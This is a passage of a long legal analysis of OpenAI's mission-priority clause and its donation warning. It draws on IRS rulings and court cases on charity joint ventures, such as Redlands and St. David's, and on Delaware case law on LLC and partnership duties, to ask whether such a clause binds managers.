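Musk's money manager, Jared Birchall, had read the 2018 warning. In his "plain vanilla" email, written the day the term sheet arrived, he called himself a "super fan of capitalism" but doubted that making "tons of money" fitted the story of a noble cause pursued for humanity. According to Courthouse News, he testified that he had thought a for-profit asking for donations "wasn't realistic", and that he had never discussed the term sheet with Musk. Birchall is the only reader of the warning whose immediate reaction is public, and he treated it as cosmetic language in an ordinary investment. But he worked for someone who did not invest, so his view is weak evidence of what the investors thought.

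Neither side's use of the box is fully convincing. The donation sentence is advice to investors about their own money, and Musk was not going to invest. It contains no promise about what OpenAI would do with his earlier gifts. But a 2018 document that put the mission ahead of profit gave poor notice that OpenAI would later drop that priority. According to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026), Musk testified that he did not object to a nonprofit having a capped for-profit arm, but that with a "super high" cap OpenAI was "really a for-profit at that point". His objection was therefore to the size of the returns, which the donation sentence does not limit.

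### What the sentence adds to the priority clause

OpenAI did not treat the donation sentence as essential. It left the sentence off the Aestas cover in April 2023 but kept the priority clause. In its tax returns for 2020 and 2021, the nonprofit listed the steps it had taken to protect its tax exemption. These included terms giving its charitable purposes priority over "maximizing profits for the other participants", but the list did not mention the donation warning. Not For Private Gain also relied on the priority clause to argue that OpenAI had a contractual duty to its mission, and quoted the clause without the donation sentence.

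The OpenAI Global notice, reproduced in the forum post *Investing in OpenAI Global, LLC is a high-risk investment*, contains both a donation sentence and a priority clause. Only the priority clause creates a duty to the mission, by requiring the company to put it first. The donation sentence warns investors that they might receive nothing, which they would have known from the rest of the notice.

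The donation warning does help managers who turn down a profit. An investor who sued them would have to explain why they objected to the returns after agreeing to think like a donor. A court might also read the warning as a sign that the drafters meant the priority clause seriously, which could help if Section 6.4 is ambiguous. But the warning doesn't help someone who thinks the managers have put profit first. Managers who sold the company's best technology to the highest bidder and paid every investor up to the cap might breach the priority clause, but they would not breach the donation warning, because advising investors to expect nothing does not forbid paying them.

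## Why charities write such clauses: the federal tax rule

Unlike the donation warning, the priority clause can also help a charity keep its exemption from federal income tax. A charity that runs its main activity through a company with investors can lose that exemption if the company serves the investors' private interests. To judge whether it does, the IRS looks at who controls the company and whether its governing contract puts the charitable purpose first.

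### From a ban to a two-part test

Section 501(c)(3) exempts organisations that operate "exclusively" for charitable purposes. In practice a charity must do so primarily, and one substantial non-charitable purpose is enough to end the exemption. The same limit applies when a charity works through an LLC, because federal tax law normally classes an LLC with two or more owners as a partnership, and the IRS treats a partnership's activities as those of its partners. It would regard the water charity in the earlier example as making and selling the filters itself. If the LLC sold them mainly for the investors' benefit, the charity would have a substantial non-charitable purpose.

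At first the IRS did not let charities act as general partners alongside investors. In 1975 its lawyers reasoned that a general partner's duty to promote the limited partners' interests was incompatible with tax exemption. A mission-priority clause is meant to remove this same conflict of duties. *Whole Hospital Joint Ventures*, a 1999 training text for IRS staff by Salins, Kindell and Friedlander, explains that a theatre charity's lawsuit ended the ban. The charity, the Plumstead Theatre Society, needed money to stage a play at the Kennedy Center in Washington, so it formed a limited partnership with itself as general partner and two individuals and a company as limited partners.

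In 1980 the Tax Court held that this did not disqualify the society from exemption. The limited partners did not control its activities or help run it, and the society did not have to repay their money from its own funds. After an appeals court agreed, the IRS adopted a two-part test. The venture must serve the charity's purposes, and the arrangement must leave the charity free to act exclusively for those purposes, with no more than incidental benefit to the investors.

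Plumstead had raised money for a single play, but in the 1990s charities began to put entire hospitals into ventures with for-profit chains. Typically each side owned half and appointed half of the board, and a subsidiary of the chain managed the hospital. According to Salins and colleagues, these ventures appealed to chains because contributing half the hospital's value in cash let a chain control the hospital and report all of the revenue in its own accounts. The IRS had approved what appeared to be several of these ventures in private rulings, according to the law firm Honigman, before it published a general position in March 1998.

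### The two hospitals in Revenue Ruling 98-15

A revenue ruling is the IRS's published view of how tax law applies to a stated set of facts. *Rev. Rul. 98-15* (1998) compares two invented charities that each own a hospital and need money. Each charity forms an LLC with a for-profit hospital company, contributes its hospital and all its other operating assets, and receives an ownership interest of equal value. Each plans to spend its distributions from the LLC on health grants. The first charity keeps its tax exemption and the second loses it.

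| | Approved venture | Rejected venture |
|---|---|---|
| Governing board | Charity picks three members, investor picks two | Each side picks three |
| Duty to the community | Overrides any duty to the owners' finances | No such term |
| Day-to-day manager | A company unrelated to either owner | A subsidiary of the investor |
| Renewal of the manager's contract | LLC and manager must both agree | Manager decides alone |
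| Changes to hospital services | Need the board's approval | Not on the list of board decisions |
| Top executives | Board selects them | Charity agrees in advance to two people who used to work for the investor |

The approved LLC must run its hospitals in a way that promotes health "for a broad cross section of its community". Its board members' duty to do this "overrides any duty they may have" to benefit the owners financially, whatever the effect on profit. The ruling also specifies that these terms are binding and enforceable under state law, and that the charity and the investor must both approve any amendment.

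Suppose each hospital has an emergency room that loses $3 million a year. At the approved hospital, the charity's three appointees can keep it open without any votes from the investor's appointees, and the investor can't claim that they owed it the $3 million. At the rejected hospital, the investor's management company might be able to close the emergency room without asking the board. If the charity's appointees objected, they would need the vote of at least one of the investor's appointees to overrule it. They would also depend on two executives who had come from the investor for their information. The agreement would not require anyone to treat patients who could not pay, which the IRS gave as one of its reasons for ending the exemption.

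A charity needs such a clause even if it holds a majority on the board, as Salins and Friedlander explain in *Update on Health Care Joint Venture Arrangements*, a later training text. Without an explicit statement that charity comes first, a court might find that the directors have a duty to maximise profits. The charity would then be legally bound to use its majority for the investors. The clause makes clear that the directors owe their duty to the charitable purpose.

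The filter company had this weakness because its operating agreement did not mention the villages, even though the charity's three directors managed the company. Its situation falls between the ruling's two hospital examples, so the ruling does not settle it.

Good wording would not have changed the result for the rejected hospital either. Salins and Friedlander considered requiring the manager to work within certain community-benefit limits, but concluded that this would not be enough because the manager would still belong to the investor. They also thought no single factor was decisive. The two hospitals differ in so many ways that the ruling does not show how much the clause is worth by itself, but two court cases give a better idea.

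### Redlands: a charity with neither the wording nor the control

A nonprofit hospital group in Redlands, California, wanted an outpatient surgery centre but lacked the money and experience to build one. In 1990 it formed a partnership with a subsidiary of Surgical Care Affiliates (SCA), a national chain, to buy 61 percent of an existing centre two blocks from its hospital. The group then created a new nonprofit, Redlands Surgical Services, whose only activity was to hold the group's share of the partnership. The IRS refused to exempt the new nonprofit from federal income tax.

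A nonprofit also lost in *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, which the U.S. Tax Court decided in 1999. The nonprofit and its for-profit partner, SCA, each chose two of the partnership's four managing directors, and any deadlock would go to arbitrators who did not have to consider charity. An SCA subsidiary had a contract to run the surgery centre for 6 percent of revenue. The contract lasted at least 15 years, and the subsidiary could extend it twice, by five years each time. The nonprofit could not give the subsidiary notice of termination unless an SCA appointee agreed. One SCA officer had signed the contract for both parties.

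The partnership agreement's opening recitals mentioned the hospital group's charitable goal of providing "comprehensive health care services at an affordable price". The court gave this little weight because it described one partner's reasons for joining, not a purpose that both had accepted. The operative terms never put charity ahead of profit. One of them restricted the general partner's power to amend the surgery centre's own partnership agreement to comply with the law, if the change would "materially reduce the economic return to the limited partners". A court could also give little weight to a notice on an agreement's cover.

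The nonprofit argued that the court should consider what the centre did rather than who controlled it. The judge disagreed, and the centre's conduct would hardly have helped the nonprofit's case. The centre gave no free care, and patients on Medi-Cal, California's health programme for people on low incomes, accounted for 0.8 percent of its procedures. In a very short opinion, *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2001), an appeals court adopted the Tax Court's finding that the nonprofit had "ceded effective control". But the Tax Court had treated no single factor as crucial, so the case leaves open whether a strong clause could have made up for weak control.

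### St. David's: good wording and doubtful control

St. David's, a charity in Austin, Texas, had a much better worded agreement. In 1996 it put all its hospitals into a partnership with HCA, a for-profit company with 180 hospitals nationwide. Under Section 3.2 of the partnership agreement, the manager "shall" run the hospitals to meet the IRS's community benefit standard. The section listed what this involved, including treating emergency patients whether or not they could pay and accepting patients on the public programmes Medicare and Medicaid.

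The IRS audited St. David's in 1998 and decided that the charity had ceded control to HCA. It revoked the charity's tax exemption back to the date it had contributed its assets, as Mondaq's *Federal Jury Issues Taxpayer Favored Ruling in Whole Hospital Joint Venture* recounts. St. David's paid the tax under protest and sued for a refund. A district court ruled for St. David's without a trial, finding "exceptional protections" in the agreement. One of these was the charity's right to appoint the board's chairman, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Court Reverses IRS on Hospital Joint Venture*.

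The government appealed. In *St. David's Health Care System v. United States of America* (2003), the Fifth Circuit considered the agreement's wording separately from the question of control, and sided with the charity on wording. The government argued that the agreement had to rank charity above other goals, not just require the manager to meet the standard. The judges answered that "shall" is mandatory and that the detailed list made the obligation even clearer. A charity can therefore meet this part of the 1998 ruling without a word like "overrides", as long as the duty is compulsory and specific.

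But the judges considered Section 3.2 useful only if St. David's could enforce it, and they doubted that it could. St. David's and HCA each appointed half of the board, so the charity could block a proposal but not start anything new. The chairman had no power to act alone. The manager was an HCA subsidiary with a contract that could run until 2050 and a fee based partly on revenue. St. David's said it could sue in a Texas court to make the manager comply, but the judges thought it unlikely that the charity would sue over every decision that put profit first.

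St. David's also had the right to dismiss the chief executive, whom the agreement required to report each year on how much charity care the hospitals gave. Apparently no one prepared a report for 1996, and St. David's did not claim to have punished the lapse. The judges saw this apparent failure to enforce a term specifically about charity care as a serious sign of weakness.

St. David's last resort was to dissolve the partnership. It could do so only if a change in the law endangered its exemption and a lawyer acceptable to both partners advised dissolving. After a dissolution, neither partner could compete in Austin for two years. HCA had hospitals elsewhere, but St. David's worked only in Austin and would in effect have ceased to exist, so HCA had little reason to fear the threat. This is perhaps the most useful part of the opinion for anyone drafting a clause, because the court gave little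 weight to a contractual right that the charity could not survive using.

The judges left open whether St. David's had lost control and sent the case back for a trial. On 4 March 2004, a jury found for the charity. The jury gave no explanation, according to Mondaq. The verdict therefore shows that a charity can keep its exemption in a venture with an evenly split board, but not whether Section 3.2 was decisive.

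The Justice Department filed a notice in May to preserve its right to appeal. Mondaq's *IRS Preserves Right to Appeal St. David's Decision* questioned whether an appeal would be wise, because the 2003 opinion already supported the IRS's general approach. By June the government had decided not to appeal, as *U.S. won't appeal jury verdict in St. David's case* (2004) reported. St. David's kept its exemption, and the 2003 opinion, which made control the central issue, remained a precedent for the IRS.

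### Ventures that are a small part of a charity's work

The hospitals in these disputes had become the charities' main or only activity. Two months after the St. David's verdict, the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 2004-51* (2004) dealt with a smaller kind of venture. A university that runs training seminars for schoolteachers on campus forms an LLC with a video company to offer the same seminars elsewhere. Each owns half and appoints three of the six directors. The university alone approves the curriculum, teaching materials and instructors, while the company chooses the locations and approves other staff such as camera operators.

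The university keeps its exemption because the venture is an insubstantial part of its activities. The facts include no clause putting education above profit, although the agreement bars the LLC from any activity that would jeopardise the exemption. The university also owes no unrelated business income tax, which charities pay on profits from a business that does not contribute importantly to their purpose. The seminars do contribute importantly, because they bring the university's teaching to people who could not attend on campus.

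Mondaq's *Court Decision and IRS Revenue Ruling Provide Additional Support* reads the ruling together with the St. David's verdict and concludes that a charity may need control only over the parts of a venture that concern its exempt purpose. That is a reasonable reading of the university's case, but it has weaker support for a whole hospital, since the jury gave no reasons for its verdict. Evans (2004), in *IRS Issues Ruling on Joint Venture with For-profit*, points out that the ruling gives no method for deciding when a venture is insubstantial and does not cover a small venture that the investor controls.

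Evans adds that the ruling applies to partnerships and to LLCs taxed as partnerships, not to a charity's shares in a corporation. A corporation normally pays its own tax, and the IRS does not usually treat the corporation's business as its shareholders' activity. A charity therefore has less of a tax reason to insist on a priority clause once its company becomes a corporation, as OpenAI's did in October 2025. Aprill argues in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the OpenAI nonprofit still qualified as a public charity after that change.

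### How closely OpenAI followed the hospital model

Before 2025, OpenAI looked more like the hospitals than the university, because the nonprofit had "invested its entire tax-exempt self" in the partnership (Jones 2025, *Public Benefit and Private Profit*). The nonprofit was better protected than the approved hospital in one respect, because its wholly owned subsidiary managed the business and the investors had no seats on the board. Its investor documents also ranked the mission above profit, much as the hospital's agreement did.

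Jones treats the nonprofit's control as a condition of tax exemption under the 1998 ruling. This is a scholar's interpretation of the structure, based on the ruling and OpenAI's 2019 announcement. Neither document shows what the drafters intended.

The nonprofit's tax returns are better evidence of a link between the clause and the exemption. The returns for 2020 and 2021 listed the priority terms as a safeguard, describing them in almost the same words that the 1998 ruling uses about the approved hospital. But the IRS suggests a safeguard in similar language in its instructions for the return, so the wording may have come from there. In its return for 2023, OpenAI wrote that each of its related organisations was "legally bound to pursue" the mission. The returns show that OpenAI presented its mission commitments to the IRS as binding, and the priority terms as protection for its exemption.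 They do not show that anyone relied on the hospital ruling when drafting the 2018 term sheet.

The two clauses also differ in ways that would matter in an audit. The hospital's clause places the duty on members of the governing board, while OpenAI's 2023 notices place it on "the Company". The hospital's clause also refers to a community standard that the IRS has used since 1969, under which an examiner can check whether the emergency room is open to everyone and count the patients who receive free care. The IRS has no comparable checklist for whether a company is making AGI benefit humanity.

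The nonprofit's control looked less secure after November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and then took him back. Jones argues that the episode proved that Microsoft's economic power was stronger than the nonprofit's legal control, since Microsoft had offered jobs to the researchers who were threatening to leave. The Fifth Circuit had asked whether a for-profit partner had "either formal or effective control", and had discounted a power that St. David's could not use without destroying itself. By that reasoning, the IRS could have questioned whether the right to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive gave the nonprofit effective control. OpenAI could fairly have answered that most of the pressure came from its own employees, and that a mass resignation can defeat the board of any organisation. If the IRS did raise the matter, the public would probably not know, because tax audits are confidential.

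### What the IRS can and cannot do

The IRS's strongest power is to revoke the charity's exemption, retroactively if necessary, as it did to St. David's. The charity then owes income tax, and its donors can no longer deduct their gifts. If the venture's business is unrelated to the charity's purpose but too small to threaten the exemption, the IRS can tax the charity's share of the income instead.

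It can also penalise insiders, as Jones mentions. Under section 4958 of the tax code, people with substantial influence over a charity who receive a benefit worth more than what they gave for it owe a 25 percent tax on the excess. If they do not repay the excess in time, they owe another 200 percent of it. The tax would apply to a manager who took an inflated salary from the charity or a company it controls, but not to one who drew a fair salary and put the investors' profits first.

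The IRS cannot use any of these powers to order a company to follow its mission-priority clause. It is not a party to the operating agreement, and it can only impose taxes or revoke the charity's exemption. In the St. David's case, the charity would have had to sue to make the manager obey Section 3.2.

Suppose the filter company had a strong clause and its managers broke it by selling the design for $50 million. The IRS could revoke the charity's exemption and tax it. The investors would keep their $20 million, the kitchen company would keep the design, and the villages would still have no filters. The penalty would fall on the charity, leaving it with less money to serve the purpose the managers had neglected.

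The threat of that penalty can still change behaviour. The Fifth Circuit observed that the hospitals in Austin apparently produced no annual report on charity care until the IRS began its audit. In a 1999 training text, Salins and colleagues also told examiners to ask whether a charity could compel its venture to meet community standards, and how it had used that power. A charity that ignores breaches therefore weakens its case for exemption. Fortune (2024) quotes Jill Horwitz, a law professor who has studied OpenAI, as saying the duty to keep such promises falls first on the board, then on regulators and courts.

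There are few published examples of the IRS acting against such ventures. In Redlands, the IRS refused an exemption to a new organisation, and in St. David's it revoked one and lost before a jury. Neither case involved an established charity permanently losing its exemption over a weak clause. The IRS also concluded in an internal memo that a partnership formed by a nonprofit to provide home infusion care failed the Plumstead test, both in its agreement and in its operations.

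The rule probably has more influence than the few public cases suggest, because lawyers draft agreements to satisfy it and charities can settle audits privately. But with so few cases, managers who ignore a clause run little visible risk of federal action. In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz warned that state and federal regulators, with their depleted budgets, would find it hard to intervene effectively at OpenAI.

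## Whether the clause binds the managers

A Delaware court, unlike the IRS, can enforce a mission-priority clause against a manager, but only if the clause created a duty and the manager broke it. Judges start with the duties Delaware law gives every manager, then look at how the agreement changes them.

### Default duties and the power to change them

Under Section 18-1104 of the LLC Act, managers owe default duties of loyalty and care if the operating agreement does not address them. Legislators added an express reference to fiduciary duties in 2013, after the Delaware Supreme Court questioned whether managers owed any by default.

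A dispute over SpaceX shares shows what the default duties require. A fund that wanted to buy the shares had taken $50 million from a Chinese company. Press coverage of the investment annoyed SpaceX, which could block the purchase, so the fund's manager expelled the investor and returned its money. The investor sued, and in *Leo Investments Hong Kong Limited v. Tomales Bay Capital Anduril III, L.P.* (2025), the Delaware Court of Chancery awarded it $1 because the manager had not been candid about the expulsion. The court rejected the investor's other claims.

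The court explained that a general partner owes its duties to the partnership and the partners as a whole, and acts in bad faith if it has "a purpose other than advancing the best interests of the partnership". The fund's manager had also wanted to protect his personal relationship with SpaceX, but that motive led to the same decision as the proper one, so he had not been disloyal.

By that standard, a manager who gives up profit purely for the public's benefit acts in bad faith, however good the cause. A manager with a commercial reason is much safer. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that a general partner was well informed and honestly meant to serve the partnership, and they accept any rational decision. If an investor overcomes the presumption by proving bad faith or a conflict of interest, the general partner must prove that the decision was entirely fair to the partnership.

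Drafters can change all of this. Delaware's policy under section 18-1101(b) is to give "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract". Under section 18-1101(c), which FindLaw reproduces, an operating agreement may expand, restrict or eliminate the duties of a member, a manager or another person, but it may not eliminate the implied covenant. Section 17-1101 contains the same rules for limited partnerships. A charity can use this power to restrict the manager's duty to earn money for investors and to add a duty to serve the mission.

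Courts require an intention to eliminate fiduciary duties to be "plain and unambiguous", according to Morris James' *Chancery Addresses Whether LLC Agreement Modified or Eliminated Fiduciary Duties*, a law firm's summary of a 2021 case. The agreement in that case restricted managers' duties "to the maximum extent permitted by applicable law" but allowed claims for bad faith and gross negligence, which would make little sense if the managers had no duties left to break. When an agreement clearly disclaims fiduciary duties, a manager owes only the duties in the contract and the implied covenant, as Morris James' *Implied Covenant of Good Faith and Fair Dealing Saves Employee's Claim* explains.

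A manager who misreads the agreement has some protection too. Under section 18-1101(d), a manager who relies on the agreement's terms in good faith is not liable for breach of fiduciary duty, unless the agreement provides otherwise. Suppose a manager turns down a lucrative contract because she honestly believes a priority clause allows it, and a court later decides the clause was only a statement of purpose. She would have fallen short of the default duties but would probably owe the investors nothing.

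### Breaking a duty without paying for it

An agreement can also leave a duty in place but remove liability for breaching it. Section 18-1101(e) and its partnership equivalent, section 17-1101(f), allow this for any breach of contract or fiduciary duty except a bad-faith violation of the implied covenant.

A long dispute over a gas pipeline business shows how much this matters. Loews, a holding company, controlled Boardwalk Pipeline Partners through Boardwalk's general partner. The general partner could buy out the public investors if a law firm gave it an acceptable opinion that the partnership's tax status was likely to reduce the maximum rates Boardwalk could charge. In 2018 it obtained one and bought them out. The Court of Chancery found that the lawyers had contrived the opinion to reach the result the general partner wanted, and awarded the investors almost $690 million.

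In *Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP v. Bandera Master Fund LP* (2022), the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the award. Under the partnership agreement, the general partner owed no damages unless it had acted in bad faith or committed fraud or wilful misconduct. Another term "conclusively presumed" good faith whenever the general partner relied on expert advice. A second law firm had advised that it would be reasonable to accept the first firm's opinion, and the court held that relying on this advice triggered the presumption.

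The Court of Chancery then dismissed the remaining claims, reasoning that a general partner presumed to have acted in good faith had not breached the agreement at all, as the Florida Bar Business Law Section's *The Latest Bandera Decision* (2026) recounts. The Supreme Court corrected this in *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP* (2025). Its earlier ruling had decided only that the general partner did not have to pay, and had left open whether the general partner had broken the agreement. The court revived a claim that Loews had interfered with the contract. Six weeks later, in *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP* (2026), it revived part of a claim that Loews had profited unjustly from the buyout.

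A mission-priority clause could therefore impose a real duty on a manager who would owe no damages for breaking it. If the agreement had a reliance term like Boardwalk's, a manager who wanted to release a risky product could hire a consultant to call it safe, and the consultant's report might settle whether the manager had acted in good faith. But Boardwalk's term covered "monetary damages", so in principle a court could still have blocked the buyout in advance. The revived claims also show that protecting the general partner does not automatically protect its parent, which in a charity's case is the charity itself.

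### What the implied covenant adds

Investors often turn to the implied covenant when they have no other claim. Courts mostly use it to fill gaps that unforeseen events have exposed, but they have also implied terms that the parties left out as "too obvious to need expression", as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Fried Frank Discusses the Obligations of LLC Directors and Managers* (2018) notes.

*Dieckman v. Regency* (2017) is an example of an obvious term. A general partner wanted to merge its partnership with an affiliate. The agreement disclaimed fiduciary duties and protected the merger from challenge if an independent committee or the outside investors approved it. An investor alleged that one committee member had left an affiliate's board to join the committee and rejoined that board once the merger closed, and that the general partner had misled investors before their vote. The agreement did not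 expressly forbid either. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because nobody would have agreed to a protection that the general partner could obtain by deceit.

But the covenant does not restore duties the parties have waived. In a case about the urgent-care company CityMD, minority owners complained that the controlling investors had made them give up certain protections to receive their payment in a merger. They lost because the operating agreement allowed it, according to Nossaman's *Lessons in LLC Governance*. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware LLC Parties Cannot Bypass Fiduciary Waivers via Implied Covenant* (2026) describes the ruling as reinforcing settled law. Good faith also means something narrower under the covenant than in fiduciary law. The covenant requires fairness to the terms and purpose of the contract, according to Morris James'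 *Chancery Rejects Attempt to Disguise Breach of Fiduciary Duty Claim*, whereas a fiduciary's good faith concerns the people the fiduciary serves.

Under a mission-priority clause, the covenant mainly keeps managers from using the mission as a pretext. A manager who delayed a product "for safety" to help a rival company that he partly owned would probably violate it. An investor could not win a claim under the covenant just by arguing that the mission has become too expensive, and a critic could not use it to turn permission to put the mission first into an obligation.

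### USACafes and the charity's directors

An agreement that deals only with the manager may leave the people who control the manager open to claims. In *In re USACafes* (1991), a partnership whose general partner was a corporation sold its assets for $72.6 million, or $10.25 per unit. Investors alleged that the buyer had paid another $15 million to $17 million to the general partner's directors, two of whom owned the general partner. The directors argued that they owed duties only to the general partner's stockholders. Chancellor William Allen disagreed, reasoning that people who control someone else's property may not deliberately use it to benefit themselves at the owner's expense.

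In the SpaceX case, the Delaware Court of Chancery treated the individual who controlled the general partner as a fiduciary for the same reason. It added that courts apply *USACafes* to disloyalty but not to carelessness.

OpenAI's nonprofit board was in a similar position, since it ran the partnership through OpenAI GP LLC. An investor could have argued that each director personally owed the partnership a duty of loyalty. It is unclear whether that would have worked, because Allen left most of the duty's scope to later cases and a nonprofit director who delays a product makes no money from the delay. The investor would reply that the directors had used the partnership's property to benefit the charity, which they also served. Delaware courts have long refused to relax a director's duty to one company just because the director also serves another.

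Even a weak claim of this kind can influence a board, because directors with a good chance of winning might still release the product rather than risk their own savings in a lawsuit over hundreds of millions of dollars. The 2018 term sheet's statement that the directors' duties "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit" seems meant to address *USACafes*. Section 17-1101(d) allows such a term because it covers the duties of any "other person" as well as those of partners.

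The same protection covers directors who put profit first. If they owe the partnership no duties, nobody can accuse them of betraying its mission, and a critic would have to rely on their duties to the charity instead.

### Permission, command or aim

A mission-priority clause may permit managers to sacrifice profit, command them to do so when the mission requires it, or merely state an aim.

Words such as "may" and "sole discretion" suggest that a clause gives managers permission rather than a duty. Partnership agreements often let a general partner with sole discretion consider whatever interests it likes and ignore the partnership's. Under Boardwalk's agreement, this freedom depended on the capacity in which the general partner acted. When it acted as general partner, it had to believe that its decision was in the partnership's best interests. When it acted in its "individual capacity",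 as it did in the buyout, it owed no fiduciary duty and did not have to act in good faith.

Delaware courts enforce such terms against investors who agreed to them. In *Norton v. K-Sea* (2013), an investor complained that the general partner had taken too much for itself in a merger. The general partner won because it had relied on an expert's opinion that the price was fair. The court said the investor was "bound by his investment decision", a phrase the Delaware Supreme Court repeated in *Boardwalk*. A charity could rely on the same strict enforcement by writing that the manager "may, in its sole discretion, put the mission ahead of profit". Investors who accepted that term would have little basis for complaint later.

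A command uses "shall" or "must" and identifies who must obey. In the St. David's hospital case, the Fifth Circuit accepted "shall" together with a detailed list of what the manager had to do. "Good faith" can also be part of a command if the agreement defines it. The agreement in *Norton* replaced fiduciary duties with a duty to act in the reasonable belief that a decision served the partnership. A charity could similarly require a manager to believe that a decision served the mission.

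Phrases such as "the company exists to" state an aim, especially in an opening recital. The recital in the Redlands surgery centre's agreement carried little weight because the operative terms did not mention charity. An aim can still help a judge interpret an unclear term, but it is a poor way to change a manager's fiduciary duties because the court will look for plain and unambiguous wording.

### A delay that costs investors $400 million

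Suppose a charity's LLC is ready to release an AI model. Its safety team has found that the model might help someone attack a power grid, and wants six months to fix it. The delay would cost investors $400 million in profit. If the LLC released the model now and an attack followed, lawsuits and lost customers would cost them $3 billion. The charity's directors manage the LLC and must decide whether to delay the release.

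If the managers think there is a 20 percent chance of an attack, an immediate release has an expected cost to investors of $600 million, so the delay saves them $200 million on average. If the chance is 2 percent, the expected cost is $60 million, and the delay leaves investors $340 million worse off on average. The two choices cost investors the same at about 13 percent. These figures exclude the harm to people who lose their electricity, so a charity might want the delay even at 2 percent.

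Assume the chance is 2 percent, and that anyone who sues has the right to do so.

| What the agreement contains | Managers delay and investors sue | Managers release now and a critic sues |
|---|---|---|
| Default duties only | Investors probably win | Critic loses |
| Permission to put the mission first | Investors lose | Critic loses |
| Command to put the mission first | Investors lose | Critic wins if the managers put profit above a mission that required delay |
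| Statement of aim | Uncertain | Critic probably loses |

Under the default duties, the investors' best evidence would be minutes recording that the managers delayed for the public's sake, because acting for a purpose other than the interests of the company and its members defeats the business judgment rule. The managers' positions at the charity would also help the investors, because a conflict of interest defeats the rule too. Without the rule's protection, the managers could owe roughly $340 million. If the chance of an attack were 20 percent, they would be safe, because a delay that saves investors money is an ordinary business decision.

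If the clause permits managers to put the mission first, they can admit that they chose the public over the investors, and the investors would have to show that safety was a pretext. The managers have an even stronger defense if the clause requires them to put the mission first, because they were following an instruction that the investors had accepted.

If the clause only states an aim, the managers would argue that loyalty to a company means loyalty to its purpose. The investors would reply that a general statement of purpose does not plainly release managers from their duty to investors. The investors probably have the better argument about the duty, but the managers may still avoid paying damages under section 18-1101(d) if they honestly relied on the statement.

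Now suppose the managers refuse to delay the release. The investors get their $400 million, and a critic claims that the managers have broken the agreement. Under the default duties the claim fails, because at a 2 percent risk an immediate release was the better choice for investors. It also fails if the agreement only permits the managers to put the mission first, since they are free not to. A clause that only states an aim does not require them to take any particular step.

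The critic has a real case only if the clause requires the managers to put the mission first. Even then, the managers will argue that their decision serves the mission. They might say that hospitals will benefit from the model six months sooner and that the profits will pay for safety research. A court would probably leave the decision alone if the minutes show that the managers seriously considered these arguments. But the critic should win if the minutes contain only the safety team's warning and a revenue forecast.

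Winning the lawsuit after the release would not achieve much. The company has gained money, so there is no obvious loss for the managers to repay, and the agreement may excuse them from damages anyway. An order to wait six months would be far more useful, but to get one the critic would have to learn of the decision and sue before the company released the model.

### Why an ordinary corporation has less room

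The managers would have had fewer options if the charity had formed an ordinary corporation. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, directors of a Delaware corporation owe duties that no contract can eliminate. The corporation's charter may excuse them from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

*eBay v. Newmark* (2010) shows what this means for a company with a social purpose. The classified-advertising site craigslist was a for-profit corporation that charged for very few of its listings. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, owned most of the stock, and eBay owned about 28 percent. Newmark and Buckmaster adopted a "poison pill", a plan that would dilute eBay's holding if eBay bought more shares. They said it would preserve craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths.

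The Court of Chancery struck down the plan. Chancellor William Chandler wrote that directors who choose a for-profit corporation must promote its value for the stockholders, and that "the 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that". Newmark and Buckmaster had enough votes to elect the board, but they could not use the board's powers against a minority stockholder to protect a culture for its own sake.

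The ruling let Newmark and Buckmaster keep running a mostly free website. The business judgment rule still protects directors who can connect a generous policy to the company's long-term value, as they can with many social policies, but it does not protect directors who openly sacrifice $400 million for humanity. Had the company been an LLC, Newmark and Buckmaster could have written the public-service purpose into the operating agreement and given themselves sole discretion to protect it. eBay could have decided whether to buy in on those terms.

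### The case that OpenAI's clause created a duty

OpenAI used LLCs and a limited partnership until October 2025, so Delaware law would have let it write a permission, a command or both. The best argument that it wrote a command starts with the wording. Under the notice, the company's "duty" to the mission must "take precedence", and people do not usually call an option a duty.

The OpenAI agreement for Aestas also grants discretion explicitly in other clauses. The company may refuse a member's withdrawal in its "sole and absolute discretion". It may force out a member whose presence it "determines in good faith" to be materially harmful, and for some legal problems it must use "reasonable discretion". These standards appear within a few paragraphs of one another, so the drafters seem to have chosen them with care. They could have made the mission's priority discretionary too, but the notice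 contains no such wording.

If the clause only protected managers, much of it would be unnecessary, because the notice already says that the company has no obligation to make a profit and may reinvest all its cash. Courts prefer an interpretation that gives each sentence its own effect, and the priority sentence would have one if it gave managers a duty to the mission.

OpenAI's public statements support the same conclusion. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI described itself as committed "legally and personally" to its mission, and it later used similar language in its tax returns and in court. Aprill and her colleagues wrote in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that investors had signed an agreement under which the partnership would operate in accordance with the nonprofit's charitable purposes. Not For Private Gain went further, arguing that the company had "contractually modified its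 fiduciary duties to match those of OpenAI-nonprofit". Section 18-1101(c) permits this because it lets an agreement expand duties as well as restrict them.

### The case that it only protected managers

Someone defending a manager who had put profit first could argue that the notice was meant to warn investors. OpenAI addressed it to prospective investors, and almost all of it covers what they cannot demand. It would be odd for the company to create its most important obligation in one sentence in the middle of a list of warnings. Contracts also often contain overlapping protections, so the priority sentence's overlap with some of the others proves little about whether it binds the managers.

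The sentence ranks a duty to the mission above an obligation to make money, but it assumes that duty already exists, and nothing else in the published text creates one. If Section 6.4 does not create one either, the defender could argue that the sentence means only that investors cannot complain when the company chooses the mission. Since the 2023 notices also put the duty on "the Company", the defender would add that the manager never promised anything.

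Fiduciary law offers an answer to the last point. Managers owe the company loyalty by default. If the company exists to advance the mission and must put it before profit, then a manager who knowingly puts profit first is disloyal to the company. On this view, the clause doesn't have to mention managers to bind them, because their ordinary duty of loyalty forbids them from knowingly violating it.

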